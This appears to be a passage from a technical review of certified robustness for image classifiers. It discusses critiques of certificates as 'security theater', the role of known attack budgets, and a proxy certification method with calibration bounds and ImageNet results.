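Even a valid certificate may guarantee less than its users expect. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified defences may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different label, but it doesn't show that the current label is right. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75 is useless, yet every image gets a certificate. An adversarial example can also be certified if it lies far enough beyond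 the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image.

They also warn that published radii help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, so only trusted users should see the radii. Users who trust the guarantee may also neglect other protection, although the certificate doesn't cover poisoned training data or model theft, and usually doesn't cover rotations.

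One reply is that partial protection is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues agree, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent. Another reply is that this is basic research for specialists, who know its limits. Cullen and colleagues note that people without technical training also make decisions based on these claims.

Cullen and colleagues' conclusion about tampering holds only if the attacker's budget is unknown. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most r, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than r. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so it has the same label, and any tampering did not change the label. They agree that this follows when the budget is known. An adversarial example made within the budget can have a certificate, but its radius cannot exceed r. However, few operators know what their attackers can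 do, and the label may be wrong even without an attack.

This reasoning also requires the distance to be the same in both directions. A one-sided blur certificate for an incoming image covers only further blurring, so it does not cover the sharper original. Such a certificate can measure robustness on clean test images but cannot screen incoming ones.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use certificates to screen incoming images, but they give up the guarantee for each individual image for speed. Their proxy runs the base classifier on one noisy copy and approves the image if the confidence exceeds a threshold. This guarantees that, on average over future images, an attack both changes the label and gets approved in at most a fraction α of cases, where α is typically 5%.

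The threshold is set by running the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. False approvals can only occur on images without a certificate, so the threshold must keep the approval rate for those images low. Because an attacker can make approval more likely, the limit on that rate must be stricter than α. For Gaussian noise the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

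The size of the calibration set restricts the radius. With n images, the method cannot verify a limit below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2% for 500 images. At r = 0.75 the limit is 0.08%, so the basic method has no results there. For a transferred Laplace certificate, the limit would be α·e^(−K·r/b), so 500 images would allow target radii up to about 3.2·b/K.

On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images and the proxy certified 56.1%. Certifying an image took one network run with the proxy instead of 1,950. Both methods used another 50 runs to choose the label, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy failed to certify an image raised the share certified to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

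In the measured results, the proxy wrongly approved 2.3% of all images. Its guarantee allows 5%, which would be about 9% of the approved images, and the errors may be concentrated in one class. An ordinary smoothing certificate has about a 0.1% chance of failing on any given image, including one an attacker selects. The proxy's guarantee, however, assumes that the clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so an attacker who can choose the image may look for one that the proxy wrongly approves. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images need the full certificate.
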